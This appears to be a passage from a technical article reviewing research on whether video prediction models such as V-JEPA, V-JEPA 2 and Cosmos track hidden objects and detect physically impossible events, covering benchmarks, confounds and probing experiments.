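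V-JEPA was trained only to fill in missing parts of videos, not to forecast, and none of these clips were in its training data. In pairwise scoring, it was right on 98% of IntPhys pairs, 66% of GRASP pairs and 62% of InfLevel pairs. A model that guessed on every hidden violation could score at most 75% on IntPhys, so V-JEPA must have detected many of them.

As a control, Garrido and colleagues ran the same test on 20 untrained networks, which have V-JEPA's architecture but random weights. If these score above 50%, something in the clips gives the answer away without any learned physics. For the breakdown by property, they compared the untrained networks with five smaller V-JEPA models trained on instructional videos. They found a reliable advantage for training on these properties (accuracy in percent):

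| Benchmark and property | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys, object permanence | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| IntPhys, continuity | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| IntPhys, shape constancy | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| GRASP, object permanence | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP, continuity | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| GRASP, support | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| GRASP, gravity | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| GRASP, inertia | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| InfLevel, object permanence | 72.1 | 52.5 |

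Training gave no reliable advantage on color constancy, solidity or collision in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel. The two InfLevel tests failed because they depend on an earlier clip that shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom, and V-JEPA's window is too short to include it. The rotating-screen test depends on both permanence and solidity, but V-JEPA's GRASP results suggest that a model can learn something about permanence without learning about solidity.

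The larger V-JEPA model also took the private IntPhys test, which has 3,600 clips per property. These are its error rates, in percent, on hidden violations only:

| | Pairs, permanence | Pairs, continuity | Single clips, permanence | Single clips, continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, average surprise | 0.6 | 0.2 | 38.9 | 31.3 |
| V-JEPA, maximum surprise | 8.2 | 25.6 | 28.1 | 43.9 |
| People | 15 | 40 | 30 | 47 |

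V-JEPA almost never picks the wrong clip in a pair, but it often fails to recognize an impossible clip judged alone. The gap is extreme for the smaller model on hidden violations of object permanence. Its error rate was 1.8% on pairs, scored by average surprise, but 47.8% on single clips, scored by maximum surprise. Its surprise values could therefore hardly identify an impossible event without a second clip for comparison.

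The length of the context also affects the scores. For GRASP and InfLevel, Garrido and colleagues used the test clips themselves to choose the context that gave each model its best result on each property, and they present the results as the best each model can achieve. With one fixed context, V-JEPA's scores dropped but stayed above chance. A later paper, *Time-JEPA* (2026), reports 57.8% on GRASP for its best model, a V-JEPA trained further on video paired with physical measurements. Its setup and averaging method differ, so this is not a direct check on the 66%.

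Short contexts usually worked best, which is odd for a test of memory. The fixed context was two frames, from which the model predicted the next 14. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the model may retain a ball visible in the current frame throughout a long prediction, but may have more difficulty recovering one that appeared early in the context and was then hidden. If so, V-JEPA succeeds mainly by predicting across the occlusion from a moment when the ball was still visible. That requires some expectation that the ball will persist, but it doesn't require the model to keep track of the ball while its input frames show only a blank screen.

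### Pixel models, language models and training data

VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored only slightly above untrained networks. The language models take in video but produce only text, so the researchers showed them both clips and asked which one broke the laws of physics. Gemini declined to choose in about 10 to 15% of cases, for example by calling both clips plausible, and the researchers counted these as errors. Qwen's probabilities for the two answers were often close to 50%.

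V-JEPA's training data made a large difference. Models trained only on Something-Something, a dataset of about 200,000 short clips of hand movements, scored close to chance on IntPhys. Instructional videos gave the best results, and 128 hours of them were enough for a model to score more than 70% on every property. Something-Something probably contains more footage than that, and one of its categories is "Uncovering something", so showing a model objects that come back into view is not enough by itself. The exact training task mattered less. Hiding patches at random instead of in large blocks lowered scores by only about five points.

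### A harder benchmark

Every test in *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) involves occlusion. Its 1,416 clips keep the four-clip design but use realistic lighting, more varied scenes and longer occlusions. In many clips, the camera causes the occlusion by turning away from an object or moving behind a wall. The four properties tested are permanence, immutability (objects keep their shape and structure), continuity and solidity. Researchers compare models on a main set of 1,012 clips. Meta keeps the labels for a held-out set of 344 clips private, so researchers have to submit answers to Meta's *Leaderboard* to get a score on it.

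| Accuracy (%) | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main | IntPhys 2, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-Predict1-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | | 96.4 | 92.4 |

Even these low scores are somewhat inflated, because for the main set Bordes and colleagues report each model's best run, usually from about a dozen with different settings. If a model guessed on all 506 pairs in twelve independent runs, its best score would average about 53.6%. Runs on the same clips are not independent, so the true boost is probably smaller, but V-JEPA's 53.8% is still hard to tell from guessing. V-JEPA 2's 57.5% is clearly higher. On the held-out set, where each model had one run, V-JEPA 2 was right on 97 of 172 pairs, which guessing would match or beat about 5% of the time.

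People also had a harder task than the predictive models, which only had to choose between the clips in each pair. Three annotators rated each clip on its own, and their majority judgment counted. When Bordes and colleagues tested the predictive models on single clips, the models performed around chance.

The language models also judged single clips by answering a yes-or-no question. A model that always answers "plausible" scores 50% on this test, so *From Priors to Perception* (2026) also reports the gap between a model's accuracy on possible clips and on impossible ones. GPT-4o scored 53.8% on the main set, and Qwen-VL 2.5 scored 52.3%. All the language models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

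A model's score can depend heavily on how researchers measure its prediction error. On the original IntPhys, Cosmos scored at chance when they compared its predictions with the real video pixel by pixel, but about 85% when they compared the internal codes it uses to represent video. A poor pixel-based score may therefore reflect the measure as much as the model. Scores also vary by layer. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that V-JEPA 2 did better on IntPhys with features from the middle of its encoder than with features from the end.

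### Why scores fell

Memory is part of the explanation. V-JEPA worked best with windows of less than three seconds, which Bordes and colleagues say makes most IntPhys 2 clips impossible to solve. A longer window did not fix the problem in one scene they examined closely, where the 20 frames of context were taken from a stretch of almost 200 and included the ball before the occlusion. V-JEPA's surprise rose when the ball moved, but at the reveal it was no higher for the impossible clips than for the possible ones.

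When the researchers turned Cosmos's internal codes back into video, the small ball faded away while it was still visible in the original. The ball never reappeared in the model's predictions, but this is weak evidence about its memory, because the model may have lost the ball before anything hid it.

Later papers have looked for the missing information with classifiers trained on the models' features. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) found that a linear classifier on V-JEPA 2's features could separate possible from impossible IntPhys 2 clips about 58% of the time. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports 78.4% for V-JEPA 2 and 76.5% for VideoMAE, a pixel model, using classifiers that could combine information across time. These classifiers learn from labeled examples, so their scores are not comparable with the surprise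 scores, but the results suggest that V-JEPA's lead over pixel models depends partly on how researchers test them. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) raises the concern that surprise pooled over a whole clip may come from something other than the violation.

### Comparing likelihoods in diffusion models

Many diffusion models generate a video from a text description and cannot continue a given clip, so the procedure for V-JEPA does not work for them. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, instead test whether such a model treats a possible clip as more likely than an impossible one. They add random noise to both clips and have the model estimate it, as in training. The loss for a clip $x$ is

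$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\, \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $x_t$ is the clip with noise added at level $t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate. They average over ten noise levels and use the same noise for both clips. The model makes an error when the impossible clip has a loss as low as the possible one's, or lower.

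The method treats a low loss as a sign that the model assigns a clip high probability, because the loss is, up to a constant, an upper bound on the negative logarithm of that probability. This inference can fail, since one clip can have a lower bound than another and still be less likely.

Yuan and colleagues tested 12 models on their own clips of collisions, cloth, fluids and shadows. Average error rates ranged from 43.6% for Hunyuan T2V to 60.8% for AnimateDiff. Some models consistently preferred the impossible version. ModelScope did so in 84.3% of comparisons with waving cloth, where the violations include parts of the cloth freezing in place. Yuan and colleagues suggest that impossible motion is sometimes simpler to model. Even so, models with lower error rates tended to generate videos that people rated as more physically consistent, with a rank correlation of 0.44.

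They also applied the method to nine models on the public IntPhys clips. Hunyuan T2V had an average error of 30.5%, and the others ranged from 43.6% to 51.1%. Unlike V-JEPA's test, this one gives the model a noisy version of the whole clip, including the ending. It therefore measures whether the beginning and end fit together, without requiring the model to predict the reveal. The published figures also don't separate visible violations from hidden ones. On permanence alone, Hunyuan's error was 30%, which is what a model would score if it made 10% errors on visible violations and guessed on all the hidden ones.

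## Does surprise at an impossible video come from the hidden object?

V-JEPA may pick out the clip in which a ball has vanished behind a screen because it predicted a ball at the reveal and the video showed an empty floor. That is the obvious explanation, but the impossible clip could also be harder to predict for several reasons that require no memory of the ball, and the score would be the same.

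| Source of the score | How it could produce a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Sudden motion | The impossible event includes a bounce, a jump or a stop, which is hard to predict in any clip |
| Appearance | A color or texture changes, and the error rises with it |
| A visible violation | The object vanishes or jumps in full view, so the model needs only the frame before |
| A short context | The context shows only the screen, and the impossible ending happens to be the harder one to predict |
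| Tuned settings | Researchers try several settings on the test clips and keep the one with the highest accuracy |

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* warns that models can partly solve many physics benchmarks using appearance, generic motion or dataset quirks.

### Motion

Garrido and colleagues noticed the effect of motion while trying to fix the gravity test in InfLevel, which V-JEPA had failed without the earlier clip of the cup. They relabeled the clips as if every cup had a bottom. V-JEPA's accuracy rose, but so did the accuracy of untrained networks. In the possible clip, an object drops into the cup and nothing more happens, but in the impossible clip it falls through and bounces on the table, so the model has an extra trajectory to predict.

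Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev designed an experiment to address this problem in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, published in November 2026. They simulated a sphere falling toward a platform that was either solid or had a gap in the middle. With each platform, the sphere either stopped at the platform's height or kept falling.

| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
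|---|---|---|
| **Solid platform** | Possible | Impossible |
| **Gap** | Impossible | Possible |

They rendered 256 versions of this scene, with different cameras, colors and sphere sizes. V-JEPA 2 received the first second of each clip and predicted the next three. On average, its error was higher when the sphere stopped, whether over the gap or on the solid platform. The impossible clips therefore had higher error than the possible ones over the gap, by 0.0069, but lower error on the platform, by 0.0067.

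With the gap, a randomly chosen impossible clip had a higher error than a randomly chosen possible one 88% of the time, so a benchmark with only that case would have made the model look good. With the solid platform, the figure was 8%. Hristov and colleagues also fitted an error threshold on 24 other versions of the scene and used it to label single clips. The threshold labeled 53.9% of clips correctly and flagged 69% of the possible clips as impossible, including every clip in which the sphere came to rest on a solid platform.

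The sphere is not the kind of hidden object that infant tests use, so the experiment is weak evidence about memory. But it does undermine the inference that higher error means the model treated the event as impossible. The results would fit a model that predicts a falling sphere will keep falling regardless of what is below it, although the experiment does not identify the cause.

Error was also related to motion in ordinary clips. In ten videos from Physion++, a collection of simulated physical interactions, the error of a smaller V-JEPA 2 had a correlation of 0.60 with the average change from one frame to the next. But when Hristov and colleagues replaced each short window of video with a single repeated frame, the error usually went up, even though nothing moved.

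### Appearance

*LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a world model that predicts features from past frames and an agent's actions. The paper compares the model's error when an object jumps to a random place with its error when the object suddenly changes color. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) repeated the comparison on 100 matched events in each of three tasks and added a new model, Fork-JEPA. In the TwoRoom task, LeWorldModel's error was 1.3 times as large after a jump as after a color change, while Fork-JEPA's was 7.5 times as large after a jump. In the other two tasks, the ratios were 2.5 and 1.9 for LeWorldModel and 3.4 and 3.0 for Fork-JEPA. Training can therefore make the error more specific to impossible motion. But both changes happen in full view, so the comparison does not involve a hidden object.

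A color change can even raise a model's error more than a violation of physics does. DINO-WM, which also takes actions as input, predicts the result of pushing a block. When Hristov and colleagues gave it the opposite of the action that had produced the video, its error rose by 0.003. A color change that altered the picture by a similar amount raised the error by 0.050.

Real objects don't abruptly change color, so a model might be right to react when one does. To account for this, the researchers also shifted the colors of whole Physion++ clips from the first frame to the last, which breaks no physical rule. V-JEPA 2's error went down slightly. Changes in appearance can therefore raise or lower the error without any change in the physics.

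They then compared what linear classifiers could predict from each model's features on 114 pairs from IntPhys 2. Each clip came in four versions: the original, one with its colors shifted, one darkened, and one with selected colors changed. One classifier predicted the version, and another predicted whether the event was possible. Both were tested on scenes that were not in the classifiers' training data.

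| Accuracy (%) | Which version (chance 25) | Possible or impossible (chance 50) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 97.7 | 57.9 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 95.3 | 49.2 |
| Simple pixel statistics | 79.1 | 50.0 |

A color shift across the whole frame is bound to be easier to detect than one missing ball, so the two columns can't be compared directly. The distances between features are more informative. In V-JEPA 2's first layer, shifting the colors moved a clip's features about 80 times as far as swapping the possible event for the impossible one. In the last layer, the ratio was about four. The encoder greatly reduces the influence of color but does not remove it.

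None of this shows what causes the prediction error, because a model's features can encode a fact that doesn't affect its error. In the sphere clips, the distance between two clips' features barely helped predict the difference in their errors. Hristov and colleagues conclude that a claim of physical surprise requires checking directly that impossible events have higher error within every relevant condition, and that a threshold set on one group of scenes still works on others.

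### Short windows and tuned settings

In the IntPhys tests, a two-frame context covers about a quarter of a second. Once the ball has been hidden for longer than that, the model's input is the same whether or not the ball is still behind the screen. Which clip the model rates as more plausible then depends on which ending is easier to predict from the screen alone. Only a window that starts while the ball is visible and runs past the reveal can link the reveal to the earlier view of the ball. Such a window can still determine which clip is rated more plausible, because much of the error elsewhere is the same in both clips.

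The score also depends on how researchers combine the windows. For IntPhys, Garrido and colleagues took the lowest surprise across several context lengths at each starting frame, partly to filter out spikes from possible but unpredictable events, such as an object entering the scene. Xie and Alanwar scored one V-JEPA 2 model at 84.2% on IntPhys with a fixed two-frame context and at 70.0% with their version of the lowest-surprise rule. A smaller model fell from 61.4% to 45.0%, which is below chance. Their version does not reproduce Garrido and colleagues' published scores, so it does not refute them, but a measure of what a model remembers should not depend this much on the scoring rule. Xie and Alanwar also found that extra training could raise the IntPhys score without a matching gain in memory.

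Picking the best result from several settings raises scores more when the group of clips is small. Bordes and colleagues report some encouraging results within IntPhys 2, such as 67.6% for V-JEPA on object permanence and 75.0% for V-JEPA 2 on continuity, both with a moving camera. Each is the best result over a range of settings, and they caution that the groups are small. If a model guessed on 50 pairs in twelve independent runs, its best run would score about 61% on average.

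In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. They tested it and three other models on IntPhys 2, again using the context length that gave the highest accuracy, and all four scored between 50% and 54%. V-JEPA 2 scored 52%, although Bordes and colleagues had reported 57.5% for it.

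Su and colleagues also plotted surprise over time for one pair of clips that all three V-JEPA models got right and one that all three got wrong. In both pairs, the curves for the possible and impossible clips were nearly the same. When the curves are that close, small disturbances can decide which has the higher average. Bordes and colleagues rendered some scenes three times to check for this, since drifting clouds or compression noise can change a model's answer even when people see no difference.

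### Surprise at the place and time of the violation

If surprise comes from the missing ball, it should appear where the ball ought to be, starting when the possible and impossible clips diverge. Yanbin Xu and Ming Bo Cai tested this in *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (November 2026). They marked the first frame in which the relevant object differed between the two clips, and the patches where it differed in each later frame. This let them compare surprise over the whole predicted video with surprise in the marked patches alone.

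They applied both measures to 150 pairs from Physical Concepts, an earlier dataset modeled on infant experiments. The model was a V-JEPA partway through training on head-camera video from infants and young children.

| | Correct in the marked patches | Wrong in the marked patches |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct over the whole frame** | 47 | 19 |
| **Wrong over the whole frame** | 24 | 60 |

The two measures disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. Of the 66 pairs that the model got right by the usual measure, 19 had no supporting signal at the violation. In one of them, the error in the marked patches was clearly higher for the *possible* clip, but slightly higher error elsewhere in the impossible clip outweighed it. The opposite also happened, where the marked patches gave the correct result but the average did not.

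This model was right on only 44% of pairs by the usual measure and 47% by the local one, so the table mostly shows how a model fails. Results for better models are mixed. On continuity, the accuracy of the model Su and colleagues trained fell from about 80% to 54% when only the marked patches counted, so most of its apparent success came from somewhere other than the violation. The accuracy of a larger V-JEPA rose from about 68% to 73%.

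Local measurement can be misleading because, in the marked patches, one clip may show a moving object, which may be harder to predict than the plain background in the other. Xu and Cai suggest, but have not tested, that this may be why three models had higher error at the violation for the possible clip of an IntPhys pair than for the impossible one. Agreement between the two measures also does not show that a model has learned anything. The measures agreed on about 89% of pairs before training, about 59% after 12,000 steps, and about 89% again at the end, when accuracy was still near 50%.

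### Filmed magic tricks

Magic tricks are impossible events that people have already rated for surprise. Xie and Alanwar ran V-JEPA 2 on clips from three collections of magic tricks. One collection has 36 videos with 99 moments that viewers rated as surprising. They tested three sizes of the model and used six measures of its response, including error over time with various context lengths, error after a correction for motion, and error around the performer's hands.

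None of the measures matched the rated moments better than motion energy, which is the amount of movement in the picture. These measures of the model's error did not distinguish a coin vanishing from a hand moving.

The result is weaker evidence about hidden objects than it may seem, because only three of the 99 moments came within a second of a closed hand visibly reopening, and only 11 within two seconds. Viewers mostly reacted at other times, when there was no particular reason to expect a large error from a model that remembered the coin. The clips are better evidence that peaks in V-JEPA 2's error are a poor guide to when something impossible happens in natural video.

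### What the controls exclude

The case for V-JEPA is strongest on the original IntPhys. Under its four-clip design, a model whose error depends only on the ending can get at most half of the comparisons right, whether the ending is hard to predict because of motion, appearance or a context that shows only the screen. V-JEPA chose wrongly in fewer than 1% of pairs with a hidden violation of permanence, so its error must depend on what happened before the screen went up. Visible violations cannot explain this result, because it covers only hidden ones.

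The untrained networks scored near chance on IntPhys, so the clips contain no cue strong enough for a random network to exploit. They did somewhat better on GRASP, which was designed for judging single videos, and Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that untrained networks could pick up irrelevant features. Testing untrained networks cannot rule out cues that only a trained network can detect, such as subtle differences in motion.

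The results by property suggest that appearance does not explain surprise in general. In GRASP, training reliably improved V-JEPA's performance on permanence, but not its ability to notice that an object had changed color. Tuned settings probably don't explain the IntPhys result either, because V-JEPA did as well on the much larger private test set. They remain a serious concern for IntPhys 2, where most scores are within a few points of chance.

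Even on IntPhys, the violation was often not the most surprising part of the clip. Garrido and colleagues tested a smaller V-JEPA model on hidden violations of permanence. Comparing the average surprise of the two clips in each pair gave the wrong answer in 1.8% of pairs, while comparing the maximum gave the wrong answer in 35.4%. In those 35.4%, some moment in the possible clip was at least as surprising as the violation.

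These controls do not rule out two explanations that require no lasting memory. One, suggested by V-JEPA's success with short contexts, is that the model predicts across the occlusion while the ball is still in view. The other involves the features that the researchers compare with the prediction. The second encoder processes the whole window, so its features for the last frames can depend on the first ones. If a ball rolls behind the screen and is missing at the reveal, the mismatch might produce unusual features that are hard to predict. The error would then rise even if the predictor had no expectation about the ball. The IntPhys scores cannot distinguish this from a real prediction of the ball, which would require examining what the model predicts for the hidden region.

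## What remains of a hidden object inside the model?

Xie and Alanwar examined V-JEPA 2's prediction for the hidden region directly. They call their method a belief probe, although it involves no trained classifier. It measures whether the predictor's output for a hidden region is closer to the region with the ball in it or to the same region without the ball.

### How the belief probe works

The test uses the pair of animated worlds in which a ball either continues along a hidden band or vanishes. The ball moves at constant speed over a textured background while up to four rectangles drift above it. The two worlds are identical until a chosen frame.

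V-JEPA 2 cuts a video into blocks that are 16 pixels square and two frames long, and computes features for each block. Xie and Alanwar remove the band's blocks from the chosen frame onward and give the encoder everything else, including four frames in which the ball is visible. The predictor then infers features for each missing block from the encoder's features and a placeholder that specifies only the block's position. Assran and colleagues used the same kind of placeholder in training. Because the encoder never receives the removed blocks, the ball can influence the inferred features only through the earlier frames.

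Xie and Alanwar also run the encoder on both complete worlds to get two sets of reference features for the band. For each two-frame step (0.27 seconds at 7.5 frames per second), they compare the inferred features with both sets around where the ball should be. The result for each step is the percentage of 60 scenes in which the inferred features were closer to those from the world with the ball.

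The infant tests put a screen in front of the object. Here the researchers withhold part of the input instead, which is more like V-JEPA 2's training task than like a ball rolling behind something.

To measure how close each comparison is, they use a signed distance:

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat z - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat z - z_{\text{present}} \rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1}$$

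Here $\hat z$ denotes the inferred features, and $z_{\text{present}}$ and $z_{\text{absent}}$ are the two references. A positive $e$ means the inferred features are closer to the world with the ball.

Suppose the two references are 100 units apart, and the inferred features are 150 units from the empty world and 148.6 from the world with the ball. Then $e = (150 - 148.6)/100 = 0.014$, and the scene counts as one where the model predicts the ball. If the second distance rises to 153, $e$ falls to $-0.030$, and the scene no longer counts as one. The distances are invented, but the values of $e$ are real averages. Xie and Alanwar measured them for ViT-H, the middle of three sizes of V-JEPA 2, in the first and second steps after the ball disappeared. With that small change in $e$, the percentage of scenes where the model predicted the ball fell from 92 to 0.

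### A moving ball and a stationary one

A model with no memory would score near zero on this test, not 50%, because it would fill the band with background, which is closer to the empty world. To find the actual floor, Xie and Alanwar draw no ball and hide the same band. In a second control, a ball rolls along the same row but leaves the frame just as the hiding begins, so the model's recent input includes a ball but gives no evidence of one in the band. They also calculate the score a model would get by freezing the picture, replacing the predictor's output with the encoder's features for the same patches when they were last visible.

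These are the results for ViT-H, as the percentage of scenes closer to the world with the ball:

| Seconds since the ball was last visible | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 2.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92 | 0 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Moving ball, never drawn | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving ball, copy of the last view | 98 | 100 | 92 | 58 | 8 |
| Stationary ball | 100 | 83 | 63 | 52 | 25 |
| Stationary ball, never drawn | 67 | 23 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
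| Stationary ball, copy of the last view | 92 | 80 | 98 | 98 | 100 |

The moving ball is gone by the second step. The control in which a ball leaves the frame gives the same percentages as the one with no ball. The ball disappears just as quickly in a smaller model, ViT-L (0% in the second step), and a larger one, ViT-g (17%). The size of the ball makes almost no difference either.

Xie and Alanwar added a third world, in which the ball stops where it was last visible, to check whether the model had predicted this. From 0.8 seconds on, the prediction was closest to the world with no ball in 60 to 97% of cases.

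ViT-H's predictions retain a stationary ball part of the time. From 0.53 seconds on, they are closer to the world with the ball in 41% of scenes on average, compared with 16% for ViT-L and 13% for ViT-g. Simply copying the last view does much better, scoring 97 to 98%. The first step is poor evidence of memory in either case, because the prediction is often closer to the world with a ball even when no ball was drawn.

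With 60 scenes per point, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, so sampling error is too small to explain the drop from 92% to 0%. The larger uncertainty is whether the result holds for other videos, because all these curves come from one renderer, with the ball on one row and moving at one speed. Xie and Alanwar have not run the two-world test on real footage of objects going behind others, and they did not test the version of V-JEPA 2 that robots use for planning.

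### When most of the frame is hidden

V-JEPA 2's training hides the same area in every frame and leaves only about a tenth of the picture visible. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) compared several ways of masking video and found that removing large blocks across space and time gave the most useful features. The belief probe's main test hides the band only after the ball has entered it and leaves the rest of the frame visible, so the predictor might fail because this masking differs from what it saw in training.

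Xie and Alanwar therefore made the test more like the models' training. They hid a block of every frame ahead of the ball and let the ball approach it for 2.1 seconds. One step after the ball entered the block, 52% of ViT-H's predictions were closer to the world with the ball, compared with 8% for ViT-L and 33% for ViT-g. After that, no model exceeded 30%.

They then hid 90% of the remaining picture, except for the ball's approach. ViT-L and ViT-g did no better, but ViT-H kept the ball for 1.1 seconds, at 87% or more in each step, while the control with no ball fell to 2% after the first step. ViT-H can therefore carry a moving ball forward, but only when little else is visible.

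The predictor may fill a gap by copying whatever surrounds it in the same frame, and use earlier frames only when there is little to copy. In another experiment, whose result is consistent with this explanation, Xie and Alanwar left the last four frames of the band visible, so that the ball was in view on both sides of the gap. A predictor that used both ends should have filled in the path between them, but only the step next to the reveal changed, rising from 0% to just 15%. The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis, partly because further training with the same style of mask made a model keep a moving ball for longer.

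This may also help reconcile the belief probe with the IntPhys scores. In the IntPhys test, the predictor infers whole future frames, so it has no visible background from the same moment to copy. Of the three model sizes, only ViT-H did well on IntPhys in Xie and Alanwar's tests (ViT-g, the largest, scored 54.2%), and only ViT-H kept the ball when most of the frame was hidden. With three models, this could easily be a coincidence, and nobody has tested the connection.

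### A ball in a closed box

In one version, an opaque box closes over the ball, giving the model a visible reason for its disappearance. The box then either moves along the row or stays put, and opens after 0.5 to 2.9 seconds. Xie and Alanwar hide the inside of the box at the moment it opens and compare the predictor's output with a full box and an empty one.

When the box had moved, ViT-H's prediction was closer to the full box in 5% of scenes after 0.53 seconds, 2% after 1.07 seconds and none after that. The figures were 3 to 17% when the box had stayed put, and 0 to 3% for boxes that had never held a ball. The predictions therefore show almost no sign that the ball is still inside.

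### The trace that remains

A score of 0% does not mean that nothing of the ball is left. General errors in the prediction pull $e$ toward zero, so Xie and Alanwar also calculate how far the inferred features lie along the line from the empty world to the world with the ball:

$$\alpha = \frac{\langle \hat z - z_{\text{absent}},\; z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rangle}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert^2}$$

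This value is 0 for the empty world and 1 for the world with the ball. For a moving ball that had been out of view for 0.53 seconds, ViT-H's prediction scored 0.43, the control with no ball scored 0.14, and the copy of the last view scored 0.87. If the trace of the ball is the score above the control, the prediction's trace was $(0.43 - 0.14)/(0.87 - 0.14)$, or about 40%, of the copy's. After 2.93 seconds, the prediction still scored 0.33, against 0.13 for the control. For an object inside a moving box, the trace fell from 41% of the copy's to 14% over the same period.

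The trace is specific to the ball's position, not just a general effect of a ball having been in the scene. When the ball left the frame instead of entering the hidden part of the band, $\alpha$ stayed within 0.03 of its value in the control with no ball.

Whether to call this memory depends on the purpose. A system that plans with the predictor's output would be working with an empty band, which is why Xie and Alanwar put the closer-world result first. But that result can hide much uncertainty. Because of V-JEPA 2's absolute-error loss, even an ideal predictor that gave the ball a 40% chance of being there would always output an empty band. An $\alpha$ of 0.43 also cannot be read as a 43% chance. Xie and Alanwar suggest calibrating both measures on a predictor for which the correct probabilities are known, but have not done so.

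### Information the predictor does not use

The ball could be missing from the prediction because the encoder failed to register it. To check, Xie and Alanwar trained a simple classifier on the encoder's features, and it detected the ball without error, even at a radius of four pixels. The ball was visible in the clips used for this test, so the result shows only that the encoder can represent a visible ball.

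The closed box is a better test because it never opened in these clips, so information about the ball had to come from earlier frames. After a box closed over a ball and moved on, a classifier could tell from the encoder's features for the box whether the ball was inside, with 91 to 100% accuracy for the full 3.5 seconds of the clip that followed. However, the encoder processes the whole window at once, so its features for the closed box can draw directly on frames where the ball was visible. The result does not show that the encoder could carry the information from one window to the next.

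Xie and Alanwar then trained a classifier to recognize the ball in the encoder's features for the hidden region, and applied it unchanged to the predictor's output. The classifier detected the ball in the box in 2% of scenes after 0.53 seconds, and in none after that. The gap between encoder and predictor therefore cannot have come from measuring them in different ways.

A classifier trained on the predictor's own output did far better, distinguishing scenes in which the ball had gone into the box from the controls 99 to 100% of the time. The earlier frames therefore affect the output, but they do not produce the features that normally indicate a ball in that place.

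Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a similar separation in an image model that counts shapes. In its last layers, a classifier could read the total with over 90% accuracy from the features of any patch containing a shape, but replacing those features with ones from an image with a different total did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the classifier did poorly, but the same replacement could change the answer from one to two.

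Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict the next state of a swinging pendulum. They could read the pendulum's energy from the network's features almost perfectly, but overwriting it with the energy of another swing had no effect on the prediction (a correlation of −0.01 between the change in energy and the change in output). When they trained a new output layer on the same features to predict how high the pendulum would swing, the same edit had a strong effect (a correlation of 0.97). They note that a network may store several copies of a quantity, in which case overwriting only one would underestimate how much the network uses it.

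The pendulum network can predict the next state without using energy, because the angle and speed it receives already determine that state. V-JEPA 2's predictor, in contrast, makes a wrong prediction when it doesn't use information about what is in the box. The most likely reason is that this mistake was seldom penalized during training on video. Xie and Alanwar found that brief extra training on boxes corrected it without changing the encoder, so the information was available in a form the predictor could learn to use.

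With real hands, the information is lost earlier, in the encoder. In Xie and Alanwar's coin clips, a classifier could detect the coin from the encoder's features with 75 to 89% accuracy while the palm was open. After the hand closed, accuracy fell to between 56 and 59%, not far above guessing. A better predictor could not make up for this, because most of the information it would need is already gone.

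### VideoMAE and Cosmos

The belief probe also works for VideoMAE, which fills in missing pixels. Xie and Alanwar remove the same band and check whether the model's predicted pixels are closer to the world with the ball. Their first version used a plain ball and gave misleading results because VideoMAE rescales the contrast within each patch. Any flat patch of color therefore matched the ball, and the model appeared to predict a ball even when the band had been hidden from the start. Using a checkered ball solved the problem.

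The larger VideoMAE model kept the largest ball, with a radius of 32 pixels, for 0.3 seconds. It filled in a ball half that size in at most 40% of scenes and never filled in the smaller ones. The base model kept none of the balls.

Cosmos-Predict1-4B predicts discrete video tokens in order, so the researchers compared how likely it considered two endings. A ball goes into a box, the box closes, and it later opens to show either the ball or nothing. They scored only the first chunk of tokens that differs between the two endings, because after that the model has already received the answer. A ball's tokens are harder to predict than those of an empty box, which counts against the ball in every scene. To correct for this, they subtracted the result for a control scene:

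$$\text{memory} = \left[\ln p(\text{ball}) - \ln p(\text{empty})\right]_{\text{test}} - \left[\ln p(\text{ball}) - \ln p(\text{empty})\right]_{\text{control}}$$

A positive value means that watching the ball go in made the model rate a full box as more likely. The control matters a great deal here:

| Box | Seconds closed | Memory, compared with no ball (nats) | Memory, compared with a ball that left the frame (nats) | Scenes above zero in the second comparison |
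|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1.07 | +35.8 | +20.7 | 97% |
| Stationary | 2.13 | +38.7 | +18.7 | 87% |
| Moving | 1.07 | +20.1 | −2.7 | 53% |
| Moving | 2.13 | +18.2 | −10.3 | 23% |

Cosmos appears to retain information about a ball hidden in either a moving or a stationary box when the control scenes never contain a ball. For the moving box, this effect disappears when the control scene also contains a ball, which leaves the frame as the box closes. A ball anywhere in the input scene makes Cosmos rate a ball in the box as more likely, whether or not it went in. Only the stationary box gives evidence that Cosmos links the ball to the box.

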